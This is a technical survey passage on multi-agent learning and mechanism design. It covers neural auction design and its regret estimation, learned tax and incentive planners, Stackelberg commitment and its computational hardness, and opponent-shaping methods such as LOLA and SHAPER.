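VCG works for any preferences, but it requires payments and maximises only welfare. Conitzer and Sandholm propose automated mechanism design, in which a computer searches for the best truthful rule for a particular group of agents. The designer supplies the possible outcomes, each agent's possible types and their probabilities, and a goal.

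The rule must specify an outcome for every combination of reports. With N agents and T possible types per agent, there are T^N combinations, just as a game with A actions per agent has A^N action profiles.

Conitzer and Sandholm prove that finding the best deterministic rule without payments is NP-hard even for two agents, because the number of types can be large. Allowing the rule to randomise makes the problem a linear program, solvable in polynomial time for any fixed number of agents. But with N agents and T types per agent, the program has at least T^N unknowns, so it becomes intractable as N grows.

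Randomising can also improve the result. In one of their examples, the first agent is equally likely to have either of two types, and the second agent has only one:

| Outcome | First agent, type 1 | First agent, type 2 | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 8 | 0 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Z | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The best deterministic truthful rule chooses Y for type 1 and X for type 2, for an average welfare of 5. Choosing Z for type 1 would produce more welfare, but a type 1 agent would then claim to be type 2 and get 1 instead of 0. If the rule flips a coin between Y and Z for type 1, the agent gets 1 on average and has no reason to lie. Average welfare rises to 5.5.

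Auctions have especially many types, since a bidder's type includes its value for every item. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, solved the linear program for two bidders and three items, with five possible values per item, so each bidder had 125 types. The program had about 100,000 unknowns and 4 million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve. Adding a third bidder would bring the constraints to more than 700 million.

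### Rules represented by neural networks

Dütting and colleagues replaced the table of outcomes with a neural network called RegretNet. It takes all bids as input and outputs each bidder's payment and its chance of getting each item. Their goal was to maximise the seller's revenue, which VCG doesn't do. The network isn't automatically truthful, so they measured how much a bidder could gain by lying:

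$$\text{regret}_i=\mathbb E_v\Big[\max_{v_i'}u_i\big(v_i;(v_i',v_{-i})\big)-u_i(v_i;v)\Big]$$

Here $v_i$ is the bidder's true type, $v_i'$ a false report and $v_{-i}$ the other bids. The payoff $u_i$ is the value of the items received minus the payment. Regret in this sense concerns a single auction and compares honesty with the best possible lie, whereas a learner's regret compares its past play with its best fixed action. Training works as follows:

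1. The program takes a batch of 128 type profiles from a sample of 640,000.
2. For every bidder in every profile, it starts with a false report and improves it in 25 gradient steps, keeping the other bids fixed.
3. It adjusts the network to raise revenue and lower the regret that these reports reveal.
4. After every 100 batches, it increases the penalty on each bidder's remaining regret.

With five bidders, step 2 takes 16,000 gradient steps per batch and 80 million per pass through the sample. Dütting and colleagues made as many as 80 passes. The number of gradient steps grows only linearly with N, but each one takes longer because the network has more inputs. Training took about nine hours for two bidders and three items, and less than 13 hours for five bidders and ten items.

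The gradient search may miss the best lie, however, and regret then looks lower than it is. Checking every possible report would require a number of evaluations that grows linearly with the number of bidders but exponentially with the number of items. You, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret*, tested how much the search misses. For ALGnet, a successor to RegretNet, they compared a quick search with a thorough one in auctions with ten items:

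| | Regret found, 3 bidders | Time | Regret found, 5 bidders | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 starting points, 100 steps each | 0.00014 | 0.6 hours | 0.00015 | 3 hours |
| 1,000 starting points, 2,000 steps each | 0.00478 | 47.6 hours | 0.00524 | 216.9 hours |

The quick search found only about 3% of the regret that the thorough one did. RegretFormer's measured regret rose 28-fold when ALGnet's search settings replaced its own. RegretNet's own search was thorough enough that other models' settings found no higher regret. The thorough search took 4.6 times as long with five bidders as with three. That is much faster than linear growth, though two group sizes are too few to establish a rate.

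You et al. reduce the computation by first looking for the best lie about each item separately, which takes time linear in the number of items, and then starting the gradient search from these lies. A few dozen such starting points gave better results within a few hours than thousands of random ones.

Other recent work deals with the missing guarantees. *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design* (2026) describes GemNet, a neural method whose auctions are exactly truthful for several bidders, and computes a certified upper limit on the revenue any truthful auction could earn, so a designer can tell how far a learned auction might be from the best one. *Advancing Differentiable Economics* (2025) introduces CAFormer, a network for combinatorial auctions that treats bidders as interchangeable and can handle input sizes it wasn't trained on, though whether it can represent the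 best auction is an open question. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* (2026) raises the possibility that RegretNet needs far more training resources with three or more bidders.

### Learning while the rules change

Under a truthful rule, agents report their true types, so the designer doesn't need to predict their behavior. *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation* (2025) points out that designers of other incentives must work out how agents will respond to each rule and how that response would change if the rule changed slightly. If the agents are learners, the designer has to wait for them to learn.

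If a principal measures welfare immediately after raising a payment, the agents will still be acting as they learned to under the old payment, and the principal could wrongly conclude that the increase had no effect. If it waits for the agents to relearn after every change, it needs a complete multi-agent training run for each payment rule it tries.

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a planner to set income taxes while simulated workers learned how to earn. The planner could see things such as the workers' trades, but not how skilled each worker was. Each change in tax rates changed the workers' rewards and therefore their best behaviour. Because the workers were also exploring, the planner got noisy evidence about the effects of its taxes.

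Zheng and colleagues addressed this by training the workers on many tax rates before the planner began to optimise. Workers faced no labour costs or taxes early in training, because high costs could have discouraged them from working at all. The researchers then phased in labour costs, followed by highly random taxes. The workers' networks received the current tax rates as input, so they learned to respond to a wide range of rates. When the planner later changed a rate, the workers only had to adjust a response they had already learned. A penalty on overly predictable behaviour also kept the workers and the planner exploring and changing gradually.

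They tested the method with four and ten workers. In a simple economy where each worker made one decision and the best choice didn't depend on what the others did, the planner found nearly the same taxes as an established formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. In a richer simulation where four workers gathered materials, traded and built houses, the learned taxes produced 8% higher welfare than Saez's formula, even though workers found ways to avoid tax. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that the ranking of tax systems depends on how one defines welfare and on workers responding only in ways the simulation includes.

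The planner's rule stays the same size as the group grows, because all workers face the same tax rates. This avoids the T^N combinations of automated mechanism design, but the planner can't tailor incentives to individual workers. The workers' learning problem still gets harder as the group grows.

### Agents that reward one another

*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) presents LIO, a method without a central planner. Each agent learns a policy for its own actions and a separate incentive function that rewards other agents depending on what they do.

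Ordinary reinforcement learning handles such payments badly. It credits an action with rewards from the same episode, but a payment changes the recipient's behaviour only after further learning, usually in later episodes. LIO therefore lets the recipients update their policies, observes a new episode, and traces the effect of the payments through those updates:

$$\nabla_{\eta_i}J_i=\sum_{j\ne i}\left(\frac{\partial\hat\theta_j}{\partial\eta_i}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{\hat\theta_j}J_i$$

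Here $\eta_i$ are the parameters of agent i's incentive function, $\hat\theta_j$ are the parameters of agent j's policy after its update, and $J_i$ is agent i's reward from the game itself. The first factor measures how the payments changed what j learned, and the second measures how j's new policy affects i. LIO also subtracts the cost of the payments. The sum has N − 1 terms, so the work grows linearly for each agent and quadratically for the group, reaching 870 terms per update with thirty agents.

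Yang and colleagues tested LIO in a game where M of N agents must pull a lever, losing 1 point of reward each, before the others can leave through a door and gain 10. Independent learners never solved it. LIO agents came close to the best total reward with two and three agents, and the method also worked with five. In a larger two-agent game about cleaning a river so that apples can grow, one agent learned to clean and the other learned to reward the cleaner.

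The incentives didn't always stay correct. In the river game, the paying agent at first rewarded successful cleaning much more than failed attempts. Once its partner cleaned reliably, it saw few failed attempts and later began to reward them too. At another point, an agent that had been cleaning consistently stopped for a while, which Yang and colleagues attribute to payments for the wrong actions.

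LIO also requires each agent to know or estimate how the others learn, including their observations and rewards. It does not ensure a fair outcome. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the prisoner's dilemma, the LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating while defecting itself. They leave open how to analyse convergence when learned incentives keep changing the game's equilibria.

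### Recommendations based on private preferences

Guresti, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025), in *Learning Recommender Mechanisms for Bayesian Stochastic Games*, trained a mediator that collects agents' reported types and then recommends a complete policy to each agent, without using payments. A navigation app similarly takes drivers' destinations and returns routes.

An agent can lie in its report and then ignore the mediator's recommendation. A driver might report a false destination so that the app sends others away from a certain road, then take that road instead of the recommended route. The mediator must therefore make honesty and obedience better for each agent than any combination of a false report and a different policy. It must also give agents a reason to report at all. To do this, it learns one set of recommendations for when everyone reports and another for each agent that might stay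 out, which makes N + 1 sets for N agents. When an agent stays out, the recommendations to the others tend to punish it as much as possible, even if they would rather not do so.

To measure an agent's best deviation exactly, the designer would have to train a new policy for that agent against the current recommendations. With thirty agents and two types, this could mean about 60 training runs for misreporting and 30 for staying out before every update of the mediator. Guresti and colleagues instead train networks to estimate the value of deviating and update them alongside the mediator. The estimates lag slightly behind the changing recommendations, but the mediator can be updated without separate training runs first. The training objective for misreporting sums one term for each combination of agent, reported type and action, so the number of terms grows linearly with N.

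The experiments used groups of 2, 10, 15 and 30 agents. The 30 agents played a driving game in which each had one of two destinations, so there were about a billion possible type profiles and the network had to generalize across them. Agents had less to gain from lying or staying out than under ordinary cooperative training. Welfare was also usually higher in the driving games, perhaps because testing deviations made the agents explore more.

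For the two-agent games, Guresti and colleagues calculated the exact gains from deviating by trying every possibility. For larger groups, they used trained networks to estimate the gains, so those figures could be too low if the networks missed profitable deviations, as the quick searches did in neural auctions.

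## One leader committing ahead of many followers

A mediator or principal announces its rules before the agents act. An agent inside the game can gain a similar advantage by announcing its own strategy and sticking to it. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a possibly randomized strategy, and the followers see it before they choose. With one follower, the outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium if the follower responds as well as it can and no other commitment would have earned the leader more.

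### Commitment with one follower

Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, use this game, in which the leader picks the row and its payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at the same time, Up earns the leader 1 more than Down whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects Up and plays Left, and each gets 1. If the leader instead commits to Down, the follower prefers Right and the leader gets 2. The leader can do better still by committing to play Up with probability p. The follower then earns p from Left and 1 − p from Right, so it is willing to play Right as long as p is at most 1/2. When it does, the leader earns 2 + p. The leader's best commitment is therefore p = 1/2, which earns it 2.5 if the follower chooses Right, although the follower is indifferent at that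 point.

Social welfare rises from 2 to 3, although the follower gets 1/2 instead of 1. In a two-agent stag hunt, both agents can gain. If the leader commits to stag, the follower's best response is stag, and each earns 1 instead of the 1/2 from hare.

A leader that commits to contributing in the public goods game loses money, because followers earn more by keeping their unit whatever the leader does. To get them to contribute, the leader would have to promise to contribute only if they do, and its action would then depend on theirs, as a mediator's does.

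In 2006, Conitzer and Sandholm showed how to find the best commitment against one follower. For each follower action y, the leader solves a linear program:

$$\max_p\sum_x p(x)\,u_1(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_x p(x)\,[\,u_2(x,y)-u_2(x,y')\,]\ge 0\ \text{ for every } y'$$

Here p(x) is the probability that the leader plays x, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the leader's and follower's payoffs. The program finds the leader's best commitment among those to which y is a best response, and the leader picks the best of the A results. In the game above, the program for Left requires p to be at least 1/2 and gives the leader at most 1. The program for Right requires p to be at most 1/2 and gives the leader 2.5. Each program has A unknowns, so the total work is polynomial in A.

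The method becomes too slow when there are exponentially many actions. Blum, Haghtalab and colleagues (2019), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria of Large General-Sum Games*, give an example in which each player chooses a set of network links, no two of which share an endpoint. Either player can compute a best response quickly, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can get arbitrarily close to the leader's best payoff.

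### Several followers

When there are two or more followers, they still face a game among themselves after the leader commits. Most researchers assume that they play a Nash equilibrium of that game. The leader has to predict the equilibrium for every commitment it considers, and a single commitment may allow several equilibria. An optimistic solution assumes that the followers play the equilibrium that is best for the leader, and a pessimistic solution assumes that they play the one that is worst for the leader.

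In a stag hunt, a leader that commits to stag guarantees cooperation if it has one follower, but not if it has two. With three agents, both followers choosing stag is an equilibrium, but so is both choosing hare, because a follower that switched to stag alone would earn nothing. An optimistic leader commits to stag and expects to earn 1, but gets nothing if the followers choose hare. A pessimistic leader commits to hare and secures 1/2.

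A pessimistic leader may have no best commitment. In an example from *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (Coniglio, Gatti and Marchesi, 2018), the leader plays the second of its two actions with probability ρ. The two followers always have an equilibrium that gives the leader 5 + 5ρ. Once ρ reaches 1/2, they also have one that gives the leader only 1. The pessimistic payoff therefore climbs towards 7.5 as ρ approaches 1/2, then drops to 1 at ρ = 1/2. An optimistic leader would set ρ = 1 and expect 10.

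Optimistic solutions can also be fragile. In another of their examples, with one parameter set to 100, the leader can get 200 by playing its two actions with equal probability. The equilibrium that gives it 200 exists only at that exact mixture, so a tiny error leaves the leader with about 50. Under the pessimistic solution, the leader always plays one action and gets 100. A leader that is still learning keeps trying slightly different mixtures, so it would rarely get the 200.

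### Why no useful approximation exists in general

Basilico, Coniglio and Gatti (2017), in *Methods for finding leader–follower equilibria with multiple followers*, show that finding the best commitment is "not in Poly-APX" unless P = NP. This means that no polynomial-time method can guarantee the leader any fixed fraction of its best payoff, or even a fraction that shrinks polynomially as the game grows. The result holds for both optimistic and pessimistic leaders with only two followers, even in a polymatrix game, where each agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-agent games.

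For the optimistic version, the proof works as follows:

1. An earlier construction turns any logical formula into a game between two followers with A actions each. It is always an equilibrium for both to play their last action. Other equilibria exist only if some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula.
2. The leader has just one action. It earns 1 from each follower that avoids its last action and $1/2^A$ from each follower that plays it.
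3. The leader's best payoff is therefore 2 if the formula can be satisfied and $2/2^A$ if it can't. With 30 actions, the second figure is about two billionths, so even a very rough approximation would settle whether the formula can be satisfied.

The leader in this proof has no choice to make, so the difficulty comes entirely from predicting what the followers will do. That difficulty grows with the number of actions, while the number of agents stays at three. The problem can therefore be hard even for a small group, though adding followers can make it larger.

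### Followers that don't randomize

The problem changes if followers can play only equilibria in which none of them randomizes. An optimistic leader can then go through every combination of follower actions and solve one linear program for each, which finds the best commitment that makes that combination an equilibrium. Coniglio and colleagues set out how the difficulty depends on the assumptions:

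| | Optimistic | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | polynomial | polynomial |
| Two followers that don't randomize | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Three or more followers that don't randomize | polynomial | not in Poly-APX |
| Two or more followers that may randomize | not in Poly-APX | not in Poly-APX |

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which grows exponentially with N. With one leader, 29 followers and two actions per agent, the optimistic method solves about 537 million linear programs.

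The pessimistic problem is harder because the leader must consider every equilibrium its commitment allows. In Coniglio and colleagues' proof for two followers, each of the leader's actions stands for a point in a network. Any point the leader plays with at least a certain small probability creates an equilibrium among the followers. At that equilibrium, the leader earns 1 minus the point's probability, but takes a large loss if it also often plays a linked point. The leader therefore does best by spreading its probability evenly over the largest set of points with no links between them, and finding that set is NP-hard. With 30 points, there are about a billion possible sets of equilibria.

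If followers don't randomize, they may also have no equilibrium to play. But if payoffs are random and agents have many actions, at least one of the leader's possible commitments almost certainly gives the followers an equilibrium.

### A leader that also makes recommendations

Conitzer and Korzhyk avoid the hardness by letting the leader coordinate its followers. The leader announces a distribution over action profiles, draws a profile from it, plays its own action and privately recommends to each follower that follower's action. As in a correlated equilibrium, no follower may gain by disobeying, but the leader needs no such constraint because it has already committed.

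They illustrate this with a game between a wildlife manager, a lion and a photographer. The manager goes to one of two open places. The lion, which only wants to avoid people, goes to one of these places or hides. The photographer gets 2 for finding the lion, 1 for staying at home and 0 for a failed trip. The manager gets 2 for being where the lion is, 1 if the lion is in the other open place and 0 if it hides. The manager's best plan is to choose an open place by coin flip, tell the lion to go to the other one and tell the photographer to stay at home, which gets the manager 1. Without recommendations, the manager can get at most 1/2, because if the lion came out more than half the time, the photographer would go looking for it and the lion would rather hide.

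The best plan solves nearly the same linear program as the best correlated equilibrium, so the program's size still grows exponentially with N. *Be a Leader or Become a Follower* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti, 2019) shows that in succinct games where the best correlated equilibrium is easy to find, the best commitment of this type is also easy to find, even with many agents.

The method also allows several leaders, each of which may withdraw from the joint commitment and become a follower. If every agent in the public goods game is a leader, their agreement can work like the mediator that contributes only if everyone commits. Ten leaders can withdraw in nearly ten million different sequences, but the agreement has to deter only the first withdrawal, which any of the ten could make. If staying in must also be worthwhile after any sequence of earlier withdrawals, finding an agreement is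 still easy in these games, but finding the best one is intractable.

### Followers that don't affect one another

If each follower's payoff depends only on its own action and the leader's, each follower can choose its best response to the leader without considering the other followers. De Nittis, Marchesi and Gatti (2018), in *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games (Extended Version)*, give the example of a guard who patrols an airport, a bank and a church while several gangs each choose one to attack. Their approach checks every combination of targets and finds both the optimistic and the pessimistic solution in polynomial time for any fixed number of gangs. With three targets, there are 9 combinations for two gangs, 59,049 for ten and about 200 trillion for thirty.

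When the number of followers isn't fixed, the problem is NP-hard. It is easier to approximate than when the followers affect one another, because a simple method guarantees a fraction of the best payoff that shrinks only polynomially. However, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant fraction unless P = NP.

However, most combinations of follower actions can never occur. If a guard has only two places to patrol and chooses the first with probability p, each gang switches targets at most once as p rises. Twenty-nine gangs therefore divide the range of p into at most 30 intervals within which no gang changes its choice, and the guard can check 30 cases instead of 537 million. Personnat, Lin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Learning to Play Multi-Follower Bayesian Stackelberg Games*. If the leader has L actions, the number of cases is at most of order $(N-1)^L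 A^{2L}$, which is polynomial in N when L is fixed but exponential in L. An optimistic leader with few actions can therefore handle many followers.

Some games in which followers affect one another are also easy to solve. In *Leadership in Singleton Congestion Games* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2018), each agent uses one resource, such as a machine, and its cost depends on how many others use it. If all agents can use the same resources and costs rise with congestion, the leader's best commitment takes polynomial time to find, whether the leader is optimistic or pessimistic, and doesn't require randomizing. But if some agents can use only certain resources, the problem is as hard to approximate as the one Basilico and colleagues studied, even if the leader has a single action.

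### The sizes that solvers have handled

Basilico and colleagues also tested how far general-purpose optimization software could get with optimistic solutions. They generated ten random games of each size and gave the software an hour for each. Average times in seconds were:

| Agents, including the leader | Full payoff table, 4 actions each | Polymatrix game, 7 actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
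| 4 | 143 | 122 |
| 5 | 2,017 | 332 |
| 6 | 2,213 | 2,063 |

The small increase from five to six agents in the middle column probably reflects the time limit. Polymatrix games are easier to solve partly because they take fewer payoffs to describe. With six agents and seven actions each, a polymatrix game takes 1,470 payoffs, while a full payoff table has more than 700,000.

Random games were much easier to approximate than the worst cases. With three agents and 40 actions each, the software couldn't find the exact solution within an hour, but it found commitments and proved that no other commitment could earn over 35% more. In the few small games where the researchers could compare optimistic and pessimistic payoffs, the two were fairly close.

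### When followers have to learn

These methods assume that followers reach an equilibrium as soon as the leader commits. If the followers are learners, the leader must wait for them to adapt after each trial commitment, as a principal must after changing its payments. Suppose the leader waits until Soleymani and Piliouras's bound guarantees that average play is within 0.01 of a coarse correlated equilibrium. If each follower has two actions, testing 100 commitments would take about 4.5 million rounds with three followers and 45 million with 300. This growth is only polynomial, but the leader still wouldn't know whether the followers would reach the same equilibrium from a different starting point.

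A leader can reduce the number of trials by calculating which small change to its commitment would help most. Niu, Wang and Ziani (2025), in *Finding a Multiple Follower Stackelberg Equilibrium*, study games in which strategies are continuous quantities, such as prices. If x is the leader's commitment, $y^*$ the followers' equilibrium and f the leader's cost, the cost changes with x at the rate

$$\nabla F(x)=\nabla_x f(x,y^*)+\sum_i\left(\frac{\partial y_i^*}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_{y_i}f(x,y^*)$$

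The sum runs over the followers, and to compute it the leader needs to know their current equilibrium and how each follower's strategy would shift in response to the leader's. Each shift depends on the others, so earlier methods inverted a matrix covering all the followers' strategies. Niu and colleagues instead add a penalty to the leader's objective when followers aren't playing best responses, and alternate between updating the followers and the leader.

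The number of gradient calculations needed is at most proportional to the square of the number of followers, so this upper limit is a hundred times higher with thirty followers than with three. Halving the permitted error multiplies the limit by at least 64. The proof assumes that the followers' game always has a single, stable equilibrium, which excludes the stag hunt. It shows only that small changes to the leader's commitment no longer help much, so a very different commitment might be better.

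The leader can learn continuously but more slowly than its followers, instead of stopping to wait for them. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this approach with one follower, setting the two learning rates so that the follower can keep up as its best response changes. With many followers, the leader would have to learn slowly enough for the whole group to settle. If the followers' play cycles or is chaotic, it may never settle, however slowly the leader learns.

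### When the leader has to learn about its followers

A leader may also not know what its followers want. Personnat and colleagues study followers whose preferences, or types, are drawn afresh each round from a distribution the leader doesn't know. The followers respond optimally at once and don't affect one another. If the leader sees their types after each round, the number of rounds it needs to come within a given average distance of the best commitment hardly depends on the number of followers. If it sees only their actions, one of the paper's bounds on the number of rounds grows as $(N-1)^L$, where $N-1$ is the number of followers and $L$ is the number of actions the leader has. Going from three followers to thirty multiplies this bound by 100 if the leader has two actions, and by ten billion if it has ten. Another bound avoids this dependence on $L$ but is exponential in the number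 of followers.

The leader in that work knows each type's payoffs. Bollini, Bacchiocchi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning in Bayesian Stackelberg Games With Unknown Follower's Types* that a leader who lacks this knowledge and sees only the follower's actions can't guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero, even with one follower. If the follower's type is revealed after each round, the leader's average regret does shrink to zero, because its total regret over T rounds grows only as about √T.

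### Planning against a known learner

A leader that knows exactly how a follower learns can sometimes do better by changing its strategy over time than by committing to any fixed one. For example, it might accept losses at first to teach the follower a habit, then exploit that habit. The extra gain can be proportional to the length of the interaction. However, *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) proves that no polynomial-time method can find a nearly optimal plan against a follower that uses multiplicative weights unless P = NP, even if the follower learns very slowly.

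*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this to all sufficiently responsive mean-based learners, which rarely play an action whose total payoff has fallen far behind another's. In the worst case, any polynomial-time planner loses at least a fixed amount per round compared with the best plan, even if the planner can randomize and the best plan can't. The proof again uses the problem of finding unlinked points in a network. The leader first uses some rounds to make an action attractive to the learner, then collects a reward from it. If the leader has prepared actions that correspond to linked points, the learner switches to other actions that limit the leader's reward.

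The result needs only one learner, so group size again isn't the cause, although the number of actions in these games grows with the number of rounds. Good fixed commitments are still easy to compute against one follower with a short list of actions. In zero-sum games, even the planning problem is easy, because a leader that plays a best response to the learner's current strategy in every round comes within the learner's regret bound of the best possible total.

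## One agent shaping how the others learn

Finding the best plan against even one known learner can be intractable, so practical shaping methods only look for a good one. Some estimate which small change to an agent's policy would steer the other agents' next learning step in a useful direction. Other methods test many strategies against learning agents and keep the ones that earn the most reward.

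### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced LOLA, the method on which most later work builds. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected total payoffs. A naive learner improves its own payoff and treats the other agent as fixed, so agent 1 would change $\theta_1$ by $\delta\nabla_1V_1$, where δ is its step size and $\nabla_1$ is the gradient with respect to $\theta_1$. LOLA adds a term for the other agent's learning:

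1. Agent 1 assumes that agent 2 is about to take one naive step, $\Delta\theta_2=\eta\nabla_2V_2$, where η is agent 2's step size.
2. Agent 1 aims for a high payoff after that step. For small steps, this payoff is approximately $V_1+(\Delta\theta_2)^{\top}\nabla_2V_1$.
3. Agent 1 differentiates this with respect to its own parameters. Agent 2's step depends on $\theta_1$, because agent 1's policy affects what pays for agent 2. LOLA keeps this dependence but ignores the way $\nabla_2V_1$ changes with $\theta_1$.

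The resulting update is

$$\delta\,\nabla_1V_1+\delta\eta\,(\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2)\,\nabla_2V_1$$

The matrix $\nabla_1\nabla_2V_2$ measures how agent 1's policy changes the direction in which agent 2 learns, and $\nabla_2V_1$ measures how much agent 2's policy matters to agent 1.

In the one-shot public goods game, the matrix is zero because contributing lowers agent 2's payoff by the same amount whatever agent 1 does. In a repeated game, agent 1 can shape agent 2's learning by reciprocating its cooperation.

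Foerster and colleagues compared LOLA agents with naive learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each agent gets −1 per round if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. Two naive learners averaged −1.98, and two LOLA agents averaged −1.06. In 81% of cases the LOLA agents' play matched tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other agent's last action. When a LOLA agent played a naive learner, the LOLA agent averaged −1.28 and the naive learner −1.54.

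### LOLA with many agents

With N agents, agent i adds one shaping term for each of the others:

$$\delta\,\nabla_iV_i+\delta\eta\sum_{j\ne i}(\nabla_i\nabla_jV_j)\,\nabla_jV_i$$

If thirty agents all use LOLA, together they compute 870 shaping terms per update, as many as LIO needs for its incentive payments. LOLA is therefore intractable for some reason other than the number of terms.

The policies can grow much faster. In the two-agent experiments, a policy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. With N agents and two actions, a policy needs $2^N+1$ probabilities, or about a billion for thirty agents. If only an agent's own last action and the number of other cooperators matter, it needs $2N+1$, or 61 for thirty agents. A neural network needn't store a separate probability for each situation, but like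 a centralised critic, it then has to generalise across them.

LOLA also needs information about every other agent. The basic version uses the others' policy parameters directly. Foerster and colleagues also tried estimating them from observed actions, in a game where two agents collect coins and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. About 80% of the coins agents picked up were their own colour when they had access to each other's parameters, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate them. In a group of thirty, each agent would have to keep 29 such estimates up to date while all the policies were changing.

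Looking only one step ahead keeps the sum simple but leaves out indirect effects. If agent 1 changes how agent 2 learns, agent 2's new policy will later change how agent 3 learns. The formula has no term for such effects, which could matter a great deal in a large group.

### When every agent tries to shape the others

LOLA assumes the other agents are naive learners. If they also use LOLA, every agent's prediction of the others' next step is wrong. *COLA* (2022) calls LOLA inconsistent for this reason and proposes a method meant to correct the inconsistency.

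In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) constructed a game in which the mistake hurts both agents. Two riders on a tandem face in opposite directions and pedal with forces $x_1$ and $x_2$. Rider i tries to minimise $(x_1+x_2)^2-2x_i$, so both want their forces to cancel, but each would rather pedal forwards. Naive learners settle where the forces add up to 1, with an average loss of 0. Each LOLA rider pedals harder because it expects the other to reduce its force in response. With a learning rate of 0.1, the total force rises to 1.33 and the average loss to 0.44.

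Adding riders with the same preferences makes this error worse. If N riders each minimise the square of the total force minus twice their own force, the version of LOLA that Letcher and colleagues analyse can come to rest only at a total force of

$$\frac{1-2\alpha(N-1)}{1-4\alpha(N-1)}$$

where α is the learning rate. With three riders and α = 0.1, the total force is 3 and the average loss is 7, compared with 1/3 for naive learners. With four riders, naive learners still settle, but LOLA agents starting near zero pedal harder and harder without limit. To prevent this, α must stay below 1/(4(N − 1)), or about 0.009 for thirty riders. This is a single artificial game, but it shows how N − 1 wrong predictions can add up instead of cancelling out.

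Predicting the others correctly would lead to a regress. An agent that expects the others to use LOLA needs third-order derivatives, and the others would then need to account for that agent's predictions in turn. Foerster and colleagues tested an agent one level above LOLA against a LOLA agent in the prisoner's dilemma, and both did slightly worse than two ordinary LOLA agents playing each other.

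Letcher and colleagues instead propose Stable Opponent Shaping, which weakens the shaping term when it conflicts with a more cautious learning rule and removes it as the agents approach a fixed point. They prove that, under mild technical conditions, any number of agents will converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it and the learning rate is small. They don't prove that this point is cooperative. Their experiments had two agents, and the method matched LOLA in the prisoner's dilemma and beat it in the tandem game.

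### Treating the others' learning as one long game

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (Khan, Willi et al., 2024) describes Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS) as a game played on top of the original one. The state of this larger game is all agents' current policies, and the shaper moves by choosing a policy for the next episode. An ordinary reinforcement learning or evolutionary method can then search for a way of playing that earns the shaper the most while the others learn. M-FOS does this without differentiating through any agent's learning.

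Khan and colleagues simplified M-FOS into SHAPER, which uses one recurrent neural network instead of two separate policies. Training is divided into trials:

1. The shaper plays an episode with the other agents.
2. The others update their policies using what happened in that episode. The shaper's parameters stay fixed, but its network keeps a memory of the episode.
3. After many episodes, the trial ends and the training algorithm adjusts the shaper's parameters to raise its total payoff over the whole trial. The next trial begins with fresh co-players.

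The shaper's memory lets it react both to actions within an episode and to changes in the others' policies between episodes. In a grid-based version of the prisoner's dilemma, SHAPER earned 22.4 per episode and its naive co-player earned 21.5, while naive learners in a baseline earned 5.6 each. But in the coin game, SHAPER earned 4.6 and its co-player lost 3.4, so a successful shaper isn't necessarily good for the others.

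Each trial contains the other agents' entire learning process, so each improvement to the shaper takes a lot of computation. With trials of 1,000 episodes and 100 rounds per episode, an evolutionary method that tests 100 candidate shapers needs at least ten million rounds for each new generation. Each trial also requires 1,000(N − 1) co-player updates, or 29,000 with thirty agents. This growth is linear in N, but the computation is already large with few agents.

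The approach also depends on the naive learners changing faster than the shaper. If every agent were a slow shaper, no agent's parameters would change within a trial, and the only learning left to shape would be changes in the agents' memories.

### Experiments with three to five agents

Souly, Willi and colleagues (2023), in *Leading the Pack*, extended both LOLA and SHAPER to more than two agents. They used four games with 3, 4 and 5 agents, making twelve combinations, and trained each with five random seeds. An episode consisted of 100 rounds and a trial of 1,000 episodes. They first placed one shaper among naive learners and then increased the number of shapers:

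| Game | What cooperation involves | Results with several SHAPER agents |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each cooperator pays 1 and gives every other agent 2 | Welfare was highest when about a third of agents were shapers, and fell when most were |
| Snowdrift | One agent is enough to clear the road, and those who shovel share the cost | More shapers raised welfare |
| Tragedy of the commons | Everyone gets 5 if enough agents cooperate, but each cooperator pays 3 | More shapers did not raise welfare |
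| Stag hunt | A hunt needs about half the group, and each hunter pays 3 | More shapers did not raise welfare |

A single SHAPER agent did better than a single LOLA agent in most of the games. It exploited its co-players in every three-agent game, but succeeded less consistently in larger groups. Its advantage over naive learning shrank as agents were added, and it had particular trouble in the commons game and the stag hunt, where agents benefit from cooperating only if a majority does.

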